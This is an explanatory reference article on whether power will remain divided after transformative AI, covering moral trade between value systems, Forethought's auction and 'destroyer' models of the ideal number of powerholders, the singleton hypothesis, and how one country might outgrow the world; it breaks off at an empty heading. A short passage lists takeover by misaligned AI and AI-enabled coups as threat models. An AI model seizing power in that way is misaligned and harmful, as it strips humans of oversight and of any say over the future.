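# Will power stay divided enough after transformative AI for different value systems to trade?

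## Why trade between value systems needs divided power

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether power will then belong to a single ruler or ruling group, several rivals, or many parties under common rules. The outcome matters because people with different moral views may one day have to divide a very large stock of resources, including other stars and galaxies. The hope is that a small group with the right moral view might then get most of what it cares about by bargaining. To bargain, the group must control something that others want or cannot take. A person, group or AI system with secure control of that kind is a powerholder.

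The main statement of this hope is *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its argument concerns people with "correct values", meaning whatever moral view is right. For readers who doubt that there are moral facts, MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) substitutes the preferences a person would have after some ideal process of reflection.

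### From a narrow target to a bargain

The argument starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures comes near the best. MacAskill defines the "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great one has at least half. Much depends on questions that most people have never considered, such as what humans owe to digital minds, whether it is good to create more happy people, and which experiences are worth the most. A society that abolished poverty and disease could still lose most of the value it might have achieved if it answered one of these questions wrongly.

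A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. If nearly everyone came to hold correct values and act on them, it would hardly matter who ruled. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected even a global dictator to find the right goals and pursue them.

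They think this is unlikely. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final ends directly, a life designed to maximise pleasure will look less and less like one designed to maximise preference satisfaction. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up very far apart after much more of it. Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more altruistic either. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

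A dilemma about moral facts underlies these points. If such facts exist, most people may find them alien and refuse to learn them or act on them. If none exist, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up with the same values. Even two hedonists could disagree about which experience is best to produce. The first half of the dilemma is less certain because it rests on a conjecture about motivation. AI advisers that reason about ethics better than any human might persuade more people than the essay suggests.

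If most people will not converge on correct values, some may, and those few could trade. The philosopher Toby Ord named this kind of exchange in *Moral Trade* (2015), which defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and sees no moral importance in animals. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each then considers the world better, at a small personal cost. Ord measures the gain against a default, meaning what would have happened without a deal. Neither party will freely accept anything worse than that default, so a party's position without a deal limits how badly it can fare with one.

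MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea on a cosmic scale. In their example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, on which a familiar sort of utopia achieves nearly all possible value. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and therefore as many flourishing lives as resources can support. The majority takes the Milky Way for its utopia and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, so each group gets a future very close to the best it can imagine.

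The majority gives up an enormous amount of matter in this bargain but very little that it values. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, puts the Milky Way at perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars and the Virgo Supercluster, the larger group of galaxies that contains it, at about 200 trillion. A majority that keeps only the Milky Way therefore keeps at most 0.2% of the stars in that supercluster alone.

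MacAskill pictures the bargaining as taking place before widespread settlement of space, so the parties would trade claims and options on places nobody has yet reached. Under a broad initial division, the utilitarians would own a small part of the claims to everything, including the Milky Way. Though a minority, they could acquire a lot by selling their claims near home, where the majority's demand is high, and buying distant ones, which the majority hardly wants. Differences over timing and risk would give them more to sell, since some groups will want goods soon while others can wait, and some will accept the chance that aliens already occupy a distant galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect superintelligent AI to make contracts enforceable and negotiation very easy, which would remove two of the reasons moral trade is rare today.

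### Easily satisfied values and linear values

The Milky Way bargain works because extra resources add less and less value for the majority, so a modest share gives them nearly everything they want. The utilitarians' values are linear, so doubling their resources doubles the value, however much they already have.

The gains from trade depend heavily on the majority's values. Suppose, for illustration, that the majority starts with claims to 99% of all galaxies and the minority with 1%, and that the minority's values are linear, so each additional galaxy is worth as much to it as the last. If the majority can obtain 99.9% of the value it seeks from a thousandth of the galaxies, it can trade away almost all the rest and lose almost nothing. The minority's result, on a scale from 0 to 1, could rise from 0.01 to nearly 1. But if the majority's values are also linear and favor a different use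 of the same galaxies, each galaxy that changes hands raises one group's result by exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so no new division is better for both groups than the original.

An exception arises when two value systems are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can nearly fully satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom, who agree to fill their shared territory with beings that are both blissful and wise. If two linear groups hold equal resources, each can reach half of its maximum alone, so both gain from using all the resources jointly only if this achieves more than half of each group's maximum.

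MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many pairs of linear views would pass this test, because each view's most efficient way to produce value is likely to be very specific, and a compromise that departs from it may lose nearly all of that value. Apparent similarity between views doesn't help, since two people who put worship above all else but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

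For some agents, compromise is worse than a fight. Tomasik describes one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If the total amount of matter is *M*, a guaranteed half is worth *M*²/4 to this agent, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2 on average, so the agent would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Much therefore depends on how common linear values will be. At present few people care what happens in distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually altruistic, which favours the hopeful case. But very rich people who have satisfied their ordinary wants will turn to their remaining ones, which need not be moral. They may collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more copies of themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in *N*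 of those with roughly linear preferences. With *N* at 1,000, altruists would be 1% of the people seriously competing for distant space, and only some of that 1% would have correct values. No data support this guess, but if it is even roughly right, the Milky Way example is close to the best case that trade can offer, and the ordinary case is much worse.

In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, he puts it at 5–10% and cites partial moral agreement combined with trade as a good reason for being comfortably above 1%. He still regards trade as the most likely way to get close to the best possible future.

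### What the bargain presupposes

Trade can lead to a near-best future only if, when the division takes place, at least one powerholder has correct values, holds resources that others cannot simply seize, and is free to use them for ends that others do not share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the minimum share of people with the correct view at about one in a million, weighted by power. If power were divided equally, that would be about 8,000 people in today's population. They name concentration of power as a separate blocker, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct view.

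If rulers were a random sample of humanity, having fewer of them would not change the average share of power held by people with good values, but that share would vary more. It would usually be zero and occasionally be very large. This variation does harm when a small share of power can secure most of the value, as in the Milky Way case, where 1% of the claims might secure nearly all of it. But if each side's value rises in proportion to its resources and the sides have nothing to trade, a 1% chance of ruling everything is worth as much, on average, as certain ownership of 1% of the galaxies. This argument for dividing power is therefore only as strong as the case for gains from trade. Other arguments do not depend on trade, including that dictatorship is unfair and that people who seize power are likely to have worse values than a random sample would.

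Security of resources matters because the terms of a bargain depend on each side's power. Tomasik illustrates this with two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human mental work. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in them. Each has a 50% chance of a victory worth 100 to it and zero to the other side, so a fight has an expected value of 50 for each. A compromise that spares the animals the ecologists care about most might be worth 60 to both. The ecologists can hold out for their 60 because they might win a fight. A movement with no prospect of winning and nothing to withhold can expect almost nothing without a deal, so its opponents need offer it almost nothing. Fighting doesn't solve the problem either, since MacAskill sees no reason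 to expect that those with correct values would win.

The freedom to use resources is a separate condition because a majority could outlaw what a minority values most, even on the minority's own property. Threats and extortion could still ruin a bargain among parties who meet every part of the premise.

### Three meanings of divided power

"Distributed power" can mean many holders of armed force, many owners of wealth, or many value systems among decision-makers. These often occur together, so it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

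Many value systems can share in decisions under one armed authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) counts a democratic world republic as an example and adds that a singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals. Moral trade could flourish in such a republic as long as it protected its citizens' holdings.

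Many groups can hold armed force and still all want the same thing. Bostrom also considers a future where every advanced culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values, and he is willing to call that a singleton too. Each culture might keep its own armed forces, but they would have no moral differences to trade over. If their shared values were mistaken, no one would be left to bargain for better ones.

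Even when wealth has many owners, the state can decide which ways of life are allowed. Private property was widespread in the nineteenth-century United States, but the federal government still pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, which the Church regarded as a defining religious practice. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this case to show that pressure to conform can change belief itself. This is worse for a minority than a poor bargain, because afterwards no one is left who wants what the minority originally wanted.

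The trade argument depends on decision-makers holding many different value systems. Separate armies and separate fortunes matter to it only because they might help keep those value systems secure.

### How the premise can fail

The most direct failure is a few people seizing power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes AI-enabled coups in which a small group inside a leading AI company, a government or both entrenches itself permanently. Such a group would probably be close-knit and have similar backgrounds, so even a dozen rulers might share a single value system.

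A single state could also come to dominate the rest, perhaps by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world if it chooses. That state would be a hegemon, meaning a state, company or coalition so much stronger than all others that they cannot effectively resist it. The effect on moral variety depends on how the hegemon is governed. Hundreds of millions of people may still have a say if its citizens share in power, but if only its rulers hold power, the outcome is much like the result of a coup.

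Power can become concentrated without force, through ownership. When machines do the work, income goes to those who own capital, and capital is distributed far more unequally than the ability to work. Forethought considers this less dangerous than a coup because capital owners are probably more varied than a group of conspirators.

AI systems might themselves take over. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, as something that could follow the first AGI. Every human powerholder would then lose the means to bargain. MacAskill allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view, but most of the reasons to doubt that humans would converge also apply to AI systems.

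The last route is early lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain possible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of the mechanisms he has in mind, including AGI-enforced institutions, space settlement and the first immortal beings. Lock-in can prevent trade even when many parties hold power, if they fix how distant galaxies will be used before anyone has worked out what those galaxies would be good for. It also makes brief concentrations of power more dangerous. If the parties are to divide space before they settle it, a ruler who holds sole power only during the years of the division could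 fix the allocation permanently.

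## How many independent powerholders trade requires

If the parties divide space before anyone settles it, the result depends on who takes part. A larger group is more likely to include somebody with correct values, but also somebody dangerous. *The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought in April 2026, estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, assuming that any two of them differ about as much as two randomly chosen living people.

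### An auction for distant galaxies

The essay's main model, credited to MacAskill, has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings, have the correct values and are strongly motivated to act on them. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" have linear values too, but want the same galaxies for something incompatible, such as untouched wilderness, copies of themselves, or minds that flourish in some other sense. "Easygoers" want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about anything beyond it.

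All of space then goes to auction. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours and leave the distant galaxies cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals buy those. Distant galaxies make up nearly all the resources, so the value of the future in the model is the bodhisattvas' share of them. If *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals all have equal wealth, that share is *B*/(*B* + *R*). If there are no bodhisattvas, it is zero.

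Suppose that each of *N* powerholders is independently a bodhisattva with probability *p* and a rival with probability *q*. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. In every other case somebody buys the distant galaxies, and any given buyer is a bodhisattva with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), so this fraction is also the bodhisattvas' expected share. Putting the two together gives:

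expected share = [*p*/(*p* + *q*)] × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

This closed form and the figures calculated from it here are this reference's own. Forethought describes the two limiting cases and plots the curve for *p* = *q* = 1 in 10,000. At those rates, the expected share of the available value is 0.01% with a single ruler, 1% with 100 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000. While *N* is small, the expected share rises almost in proportion to *N*, because each new powerholder is another chance of getting a bodhisattva. Beyond about 10,000, adding powerholders mostly makes the result more predictable. With 10,000 powerholders, there is still a 37% chance that none of them is a bodhisattva.

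The expected share rises from 0.01% to 50% only because the easygoers are willing to sell. If each powerholder kept an equal slice of space and used it alone, the expected share would stay at 0.01% however many there were. The model also assumes that powerholders own resources rather than vote on how to use them. One bodhisattva with a ten-thousandth of the world's wealth can buy every distant galaxy if no rival bids against her, but with one vote in 10,000 she would lose to any majority that wanted something else.

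### How rare are bodhisattvas?

Forethought estimates *p* by multiplying three guesses. It guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good as they see it, that 10% to 50% of those people reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of that smaller group start from the right intuitions. The product runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. At 1 in 4, a handful of powerholders would probably include a bodhisattva, while at 1 in a million it would take about a million powerholders. If every order of magnitude in this range is equally likely, each tenfold increase in *N* adds roughly the same expected value until *N* reaches 100,000 to a million. The upper end of the recommended range comes partly from this calculation, so it depends heavily on how pessimistic the lowest guess is.

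The rate of rivals matters at least as much, because it limits how high the expected share can go. Forethought expects it to be fairly close to the rate of bodhisattvas, since both types care about distant galaxies and can use almost unlimited resources. But it allows that the two rates may not be closely linked, and rivals could be far more common. If bodhisattvas were 1 in 10,000 and rivals 99 in 10,000, the expected share would be 0.95% with 300 powerholders and could never exceed 1%, so expanding the group to a million would barely raise it.

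The ceiling also assumes equal wealth. Easygoers can be much richer than bodhisattvas without doing any harm, because only rivals bid for the same galaxies as bodhisattvas. In a large group with *p* = *q*, the ceiling would fall from 50% to about 9% if the average rival owned ten times as much as the average bodhisattva. Such a gap is easy to imagine if people who want resources for themselves spend the preceding years accumulating them while bodhisattvas give theirs away.

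### Destroyers

A fourth type of powerholder, the "destroyer", makes a larger group riskier. Destroyers are able and willing to ruin the future for everyone. One might start a race into space that wastes most of the resources there. Another might trigger false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outward and destroy whatever it reached. Some would value such an act for its own sake, while others would threaten it to extract concessions and might carry out the threat.

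The model sets the value of the future to zero if even one destroyer is present. With destroyers at rate *d*, the bodhisattvas' expected share becomes:

expected share = [*p*/(*p* + *q*)] × [(1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)ᴺ]

The second bracket is the chance that the group contains no destroyer and at least one buyer for the distant galaxies. The table again uses *p* = *q* = 1 in 10,000.

| Number of powerholders | Expected share, no destroyers | Expected share, *d* = 1 in a million |
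|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

The best number, *N*, is about 26,500, which gives 48%. For small rates, it is approximately ln(1 + (*p* + *q*)/*d*)/(*p* + *q*). Because *d* appears only inside the logarithm, the best *N* changes fairly little even if the guess about destroyers is very wrong. Forethought puts their rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and calls this a wild guess. Across that range, the best *N* goes only from about 5,500 to about 49,500. The rates of bodhisattvas and rivals matter far more. With *d* at 1 in a million, the best *N* is around 20 if *p* and *q* are both 1 in 4, and around 550,000 if both are 1 in a million. Forethought's own version, which averages over its guesses, peaks at about 10,000, the lower end of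 its recommended range.

Taken literally, the table implies that sharing power among all eight billion people would be disastrous. That result depends on one person being able to destroy everything, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. Other powerholders would probably foresee the danger, and they could demand verifiable commitments from anyone they suspected before letting that person leave the solar system. Such precautions could help nearly as much as keeping the group small. With a million powerholders, stopping nine in ten would-be destroyers would raise the expected share from 18% to 45%, while cutting the group to 26,500 would raise it to 48%.

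Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the model, but a comment exchange on MacAskill and Moorhouse's earlier essay is relevant. One of the two agreed with a reader that concentrated power does harm by making the share held by good people more variable, but added that views on which good things have diminishing returns tend to give more weight to bad things. On such a view, the expected amount of bad might also grow with the number of actors. The destroyer model leaves this out because its worst outcome is zero. If some powerholders would use their galaxies to create great suffering, the best number of powerholders could be lower than the table suggests, even if none of them could destroy the whole future.

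### Goods that everyone values a little

The auction model works only if most powerholders are easygoers. Forethought concedes that a few bodhisattvas no longer add much once more than about a tenth of powerholders are likely to be rivals. In that case, the essay relies on a different kind of trade, which Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor explain in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, but that none of them may want enough to pay for alone. Relieving poverty in distant countries is an example.

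They imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with "consensium", a placeholder for whatever everybody values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Each person values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the same quantity of consensium and doesn't care about anyone else's. Without a deal, everyone chooses simulations. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of consensium, which she values as much as a thousand galaxies of her own simulations.

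The minimum group size depends on how much each person values the shared good. If *N* people each move one unit from private to shared use, and each values a private unit at 1 and a shared unit at *m*, then each loses 1 and gains *m* × *N*. Each therefore benefits only if *N* is more than 1/*m*. The gain from a shared good keeps growing with the number of contributors, whereas two people with linear values who use the same galaxies to satisfy both their wishes can at most double what each gets alone.

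Forethought treats every order of magnitude of *m* between one in a million and 1 as equally likely. On that assumption, ten powerholders have a one in six chance of being enough, a thousand have an even chance, and a million are certain to be enough. This is the second source of the upper end of its range. Forethought excludes much smaller weights because a preference that weak may be psychologically indistinguishable from none, and because people who held it could probably find a better deal with some smaller group.

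Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor are less sure about the cut-off, and find it somewhat plausible that people will value private goods a few billion times as much as shared ones. In their example, the ratio is five billion, and 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. If these people coordinate, they spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on consensium. Without coordination they spend nothing on consensium, and neither does a single ruler with the same tastes, who spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on simulations. With preferences like these, even a million powerholders would be far too few.

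A large enough group still has to agree, and each member does best if the others contribute and she does not. The paper examines contracts under which each person contributes only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone to sign, one refusal is enough to block it. If 90% is enough, each person has reason to hope that the deal will succeed without her. Superintelligent AI might make negotiation easier, but it could also help people change their own values so that they no longer want the shared good. A scheme that asks only those who want the good to contribute would then exempt them. The paper finds no voluntary scheme that reliably overcomes this free-riding, and it favours a government that can tax widely distributed wealth. The argument therefore supports having many powerholders only where something can make them contribute.

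A larger group may also split. Someone who values her nation's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. Forethought's essay argues that population growth alone can cause such a split, but its example doesn't work. It starts with ten people from ten nations who weight copies of themselves at 1, national glory at 0.8 and universal pleasure at 0.11. They choose pleasure, which gives each person 1.1. The essay then doubles the population to two people per nation and concludes that everyone will now prefer national glory. But glory would give each person 1.6 and pleasure 2.2, so they would still choose pleasure. A split needs uneven growth. If all ten newcomers came from one nation, its eleven members would each get 8.8 from glory and only 2.2 from pleasure.

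With some kinds of preferences, having more powerholders does not increase funding for shared goods, even if they coordinate. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes regardless of how much those causes achieve per dollar, so neither coordination nor the number of powerholders affects how much they give. If people's private wants can be fully satisfied, a lone ruler may even fund more of the shared good than a coordinated crowd, because only one person's wants have to be met first.

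The shared good is also not always worth having. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor mention that people might unite around excessive punishment of wrongdoers or leaving huge regions of space empty. This kind of trade moves resources towards what many people value a little, which is good only if their shared values include the correct ones.

### Disagreement among equals

In both models, each person's values develop mostly independently of other people's. But powerholders might improve their values by arguing with one another. A dictator surrounded by people who depend on him will hear few forceful objections to his moral views, and so will a small group with one ideology. Powerholders who are equals can object to each other's views without fear. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes with the first ten to a hundred powerholders, or when a second group with a different ideology joins the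 first. The benefit also requires powerholders to spend time with each other rather than with human or AI flatterers.

Having more powerholders might help by making it more likely that a rare moral view has a "champion". For example, if most people care only about conscious experience but a quite different kind of good also exists, one powerholder who recognises it could have AI systems develop the case for it and then persuade the rest. The philosophers C. Thi Nguyen and Olivia Bailey defend a similar idea without reference to AI. They suggest, in the outline of their paper in progress *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (2025), that a society with both fierce campaigners for justice and kind, empathetic people is more likely to reach the correct moral outcome. Eric Schwitzgebel discusses a draft of the paper in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) and reports their view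 that most unusual moral visions will be mistaken but a few may be real advances, as the first abolitionists' vision was.

Abolitionism is better evidence for letting people speak than for giving them power, because many early abolitionists had little power and still changed the minds of people who had a great deal. Forethought answers that outsiders may lack the AI labour to develop their ideas, and that people who depend on the powerful may be afraid to argue for them. Value systems may also not need champions. The essay describes "superreflectors", who would instruct their AI systems to build the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. If between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would do this, a group of 10,000 is likely to contain one, and further members add little to the quality of reflection.

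### A thousand officials, a few value systems

All these numbers depend on the assumption that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought calls this a major limitation of its modelling, and a particularly serious one when a small group seizes power together. Its best guess for the ideal number is above the range its models give, but for other reasons, such as the unfairness of concentrated power.

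Similarity among powerholders lowers the expected share. Suppose a thousand officials from one faction hold all the power, and 990 of them adopt the faction's values while the other ten reach their own views. Together they hold about eleven independent value systems. With *p* = *q* = 1 in 10,000 and no destroyers, the expected share is about 0.1%, the same as for eleven people picked at random from the world's population, compared with 9% for a thousand independent people. If the faction instead consisted of five equal cliques, each with a single set of values, the share would be 0.05%. If the faction promoted only people who accepted its doctrine, even the ten dissenters would probably be more like their colleagues than like humanity at large.

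Reflection might undo some of this. Another comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay suggests picturing moral views as points that drift at random from a common origin. The expected distance between any two grows with the square root of time, and is always about 1.4 times the expected distance of either from the origin. On this picture, officials who start with identical values could end up far apart if they drift independently. But people who read the same arguments, fear the same superiors and consult the same AI adviser will tend to drift together, and a shared adviser could have this effect even on a million people who began with very different views.

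Similarity does less damage to the funding of shared goods. If a thousand officials each want copies of themselves and all care slightly about some common ideal, they count as a thousand contributors when they decide whether to pool their resources, though the ideal they fund will be their faction's. The auction, by contrast, depends on how many separate chances there are that someone has correct values, so conformity can make a very large ruling class count for little. If all but 1 in 10,000 members of a ruling party of a million adopt the party's values, the party has about 101 independent value systems, which gives an expected share of 1%. A thousand people chosen by lot from the whole world would give 9%.

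## The view that power will gather in one place

People may not be able to choose how many powerholders there are. Some writers expect technology to push the number towards one, regardless of how many would be best for trade. Bostrom's version of this view is the oldest and concerns the very long run. More recent versions describe how a particular country, company or ruler could use advanced AI to get ahead of everyone else.

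### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he called this "more likely true than not". The hypothesis has no deadline. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach.

His first argument is an extrapolation from history. People lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and institutions of global governance. The latest steps support the extrapolation less well, because a nation state can tax its cities and send police into them, while an alliance usually has no such power over its members. More alliances therefore do not necessarily bring a singleton closer. The trend also needs testing against the record of how states have merged and broken up.

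Bostrom also argues that technologies such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI could help a singleton form and perhaps keep it in power permanently. But he accepts that technology can also have the opposite effect. Cryptography makes it harder for a central authority to control what people do online, where a growing share of life and business takes place.

A third possibility is a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. Whoever made it might get so far ahead that they could stop everyone else from catching up. This would not require centuries of gradual integration or anyone's consent. Later writers have developed this possibility the most. However, it is unclear whether any lead would be large enough and last long enough for its holder to do this.

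Finally, people might create a singleton because they want one. Independent powers may be unable to avoid arms races, or a race to settle space that uses up much of the resources they are competing for. Support for a common authority could grow as these problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. However, those wars were about as strong a push as one could imagine, and neither body came close to being a singleton. Bostrom acknowledges that people may resist a singleton if they expect it to do more harm than good.

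Some of these routes would leave more room for moral trade than others. A singleton created by agreement to solve shared problems would probably have to leave its founders some of what they own, while one that grew out of a sudden technological lead would not have to. The breakthrough argument therefore matters most for the prospects of trade.

### How a small lead could become a large one

Suppose one country's output is 1.2, another's is 1.0, and both grow by 3% a year. The first country's output will stay 20% larger than the second's for as long as this continues. This is exponential growth, described by the equation *dY*/*dt* = *gY*, where *Y* is output, *t* is time and *g* is a fixed growth rate.

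Now suppose instead that *dY*/*dt* = *Y*². The growth rate is *dY*/*dt* divided by *Y*, which here equals *Y* itself, so the larger economy grows faster. Starting from *Y*₀, output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *Y*₀*t*). The same two countries then move apart:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 58% |
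| 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.83 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 | 98% |

The gap hardly looks alarming for most of this period, but then it widens suddenly. Shortly after the last row, the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it must stop describing a real economy before then.

The follower is on the same curve as the leader, one-sixth of a time unit behind. That delay never changes, but the leader's advantage increases as growth speeds up. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the same point about AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, the same few months' lead could mean a vastly more powerful system.

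If *dY*/*dt* = *Y*ⁿ, the ratio between the two countries widens whenever *n* is above 1, not only when it is 2, and narrows whenever *n* is below 1. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI would push *n* above 1 once it can automate physical as well as mental work. An economy can already turn its output into more machines. AGI would let it turn output into more workers too, and they would produce more output, which could be turned into still more workers. Doubling both labour and machines roughly doubles output, which by itself gives only exponential growth. But some of the new workers would also improve technology, and that would raise the growth rate. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

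Davidson's argument also depends on growth becoming extremely fast. National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, and he thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He finds it plausible that the best possible technology would allow doubling in weeks.

The equation leaves out any ceiling on growth. If both countries had to stop at an output of 30, perhaps because they ran out of energy or land, the leader would get there at time 0.8 and the follower at about 0.97. The leader would be far ahead for a while, and then the follower would catch up. A huge but temporary lead would matter only if the leader used it to gain something permanent, such as weapons that nobody else could match or control of resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took the rest would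 have no serious economic rival. Davidson adds that a race for space would create dominance only if the winner's share of space were larger than its existing share of world output. A country with 60% of world output that got 60% of the solar system would keep the position it already had.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The equation also assumes that countries neither trade with nor copy from one another. Once countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. Forethought's essay gives the example of the United States, which has about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster than it did. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output.

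Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output by leading in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's grows eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73%. The share itself can't grow eightfold because it is already a quarter. China might also pass one half if it led in AI. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so as a bloc they would not need such a rise.

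A bloc of that size would still depend on outsiders. Advanced chips, for example, require equipment and skills from many countries. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It might not have to cut off trade, since threatening to do so could get it terms that preserved its lead.

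He takes copying more seriously as an objection. The leading country has to make discoveries that others can then imitate, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods. AI has also spread through imitation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed, and OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build when it announced the model with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A buyer can also take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

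Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to use their AI abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American companies would earn more by putting their AI to work there than by keeping it at home. Davidson pictures American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots with German machines. Each generation of robots could then build the next in the same places, so a large part of the new economy would be outside the leader's borders from the beginning.

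Copying could slow down once AI systems did most of the research. Few people would then know the important secrets, so rivals would have few employees to hire or bribe, and the leader would have better AI to defend its computers. This reply is strongest for research inside a single company. It hardly applies to robots sold abroad, because foreign customers could study them.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The American government would have to block sales that would make the country richer. It would also have to exclude friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies form a coalition and extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian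 countries. That would leave many governments in power within the coalition, and its members' values would probably vary much more than those of one ruling group.

If 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Members of such a coalition who foresee this may prefer that nobody start the process. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

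RAND, an American research organisation, describes the same dispute without the growth equation. One view is that AGI will spread as earlier technologies did, so rivals will catch up and only the speed is uncertain. The other is that AGI may be unusual in letting a leader entrench itself permanently. Davidson's conditions suggest that which view proves right depends partly on policy. Economic forces might create the lead, but by default they would also spread the technology, and a government would have to work against them to keep the lead. His analysis sets aside war, so it does not cover whether other states would use force before the gap became too wide.

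### Seizing a state from within

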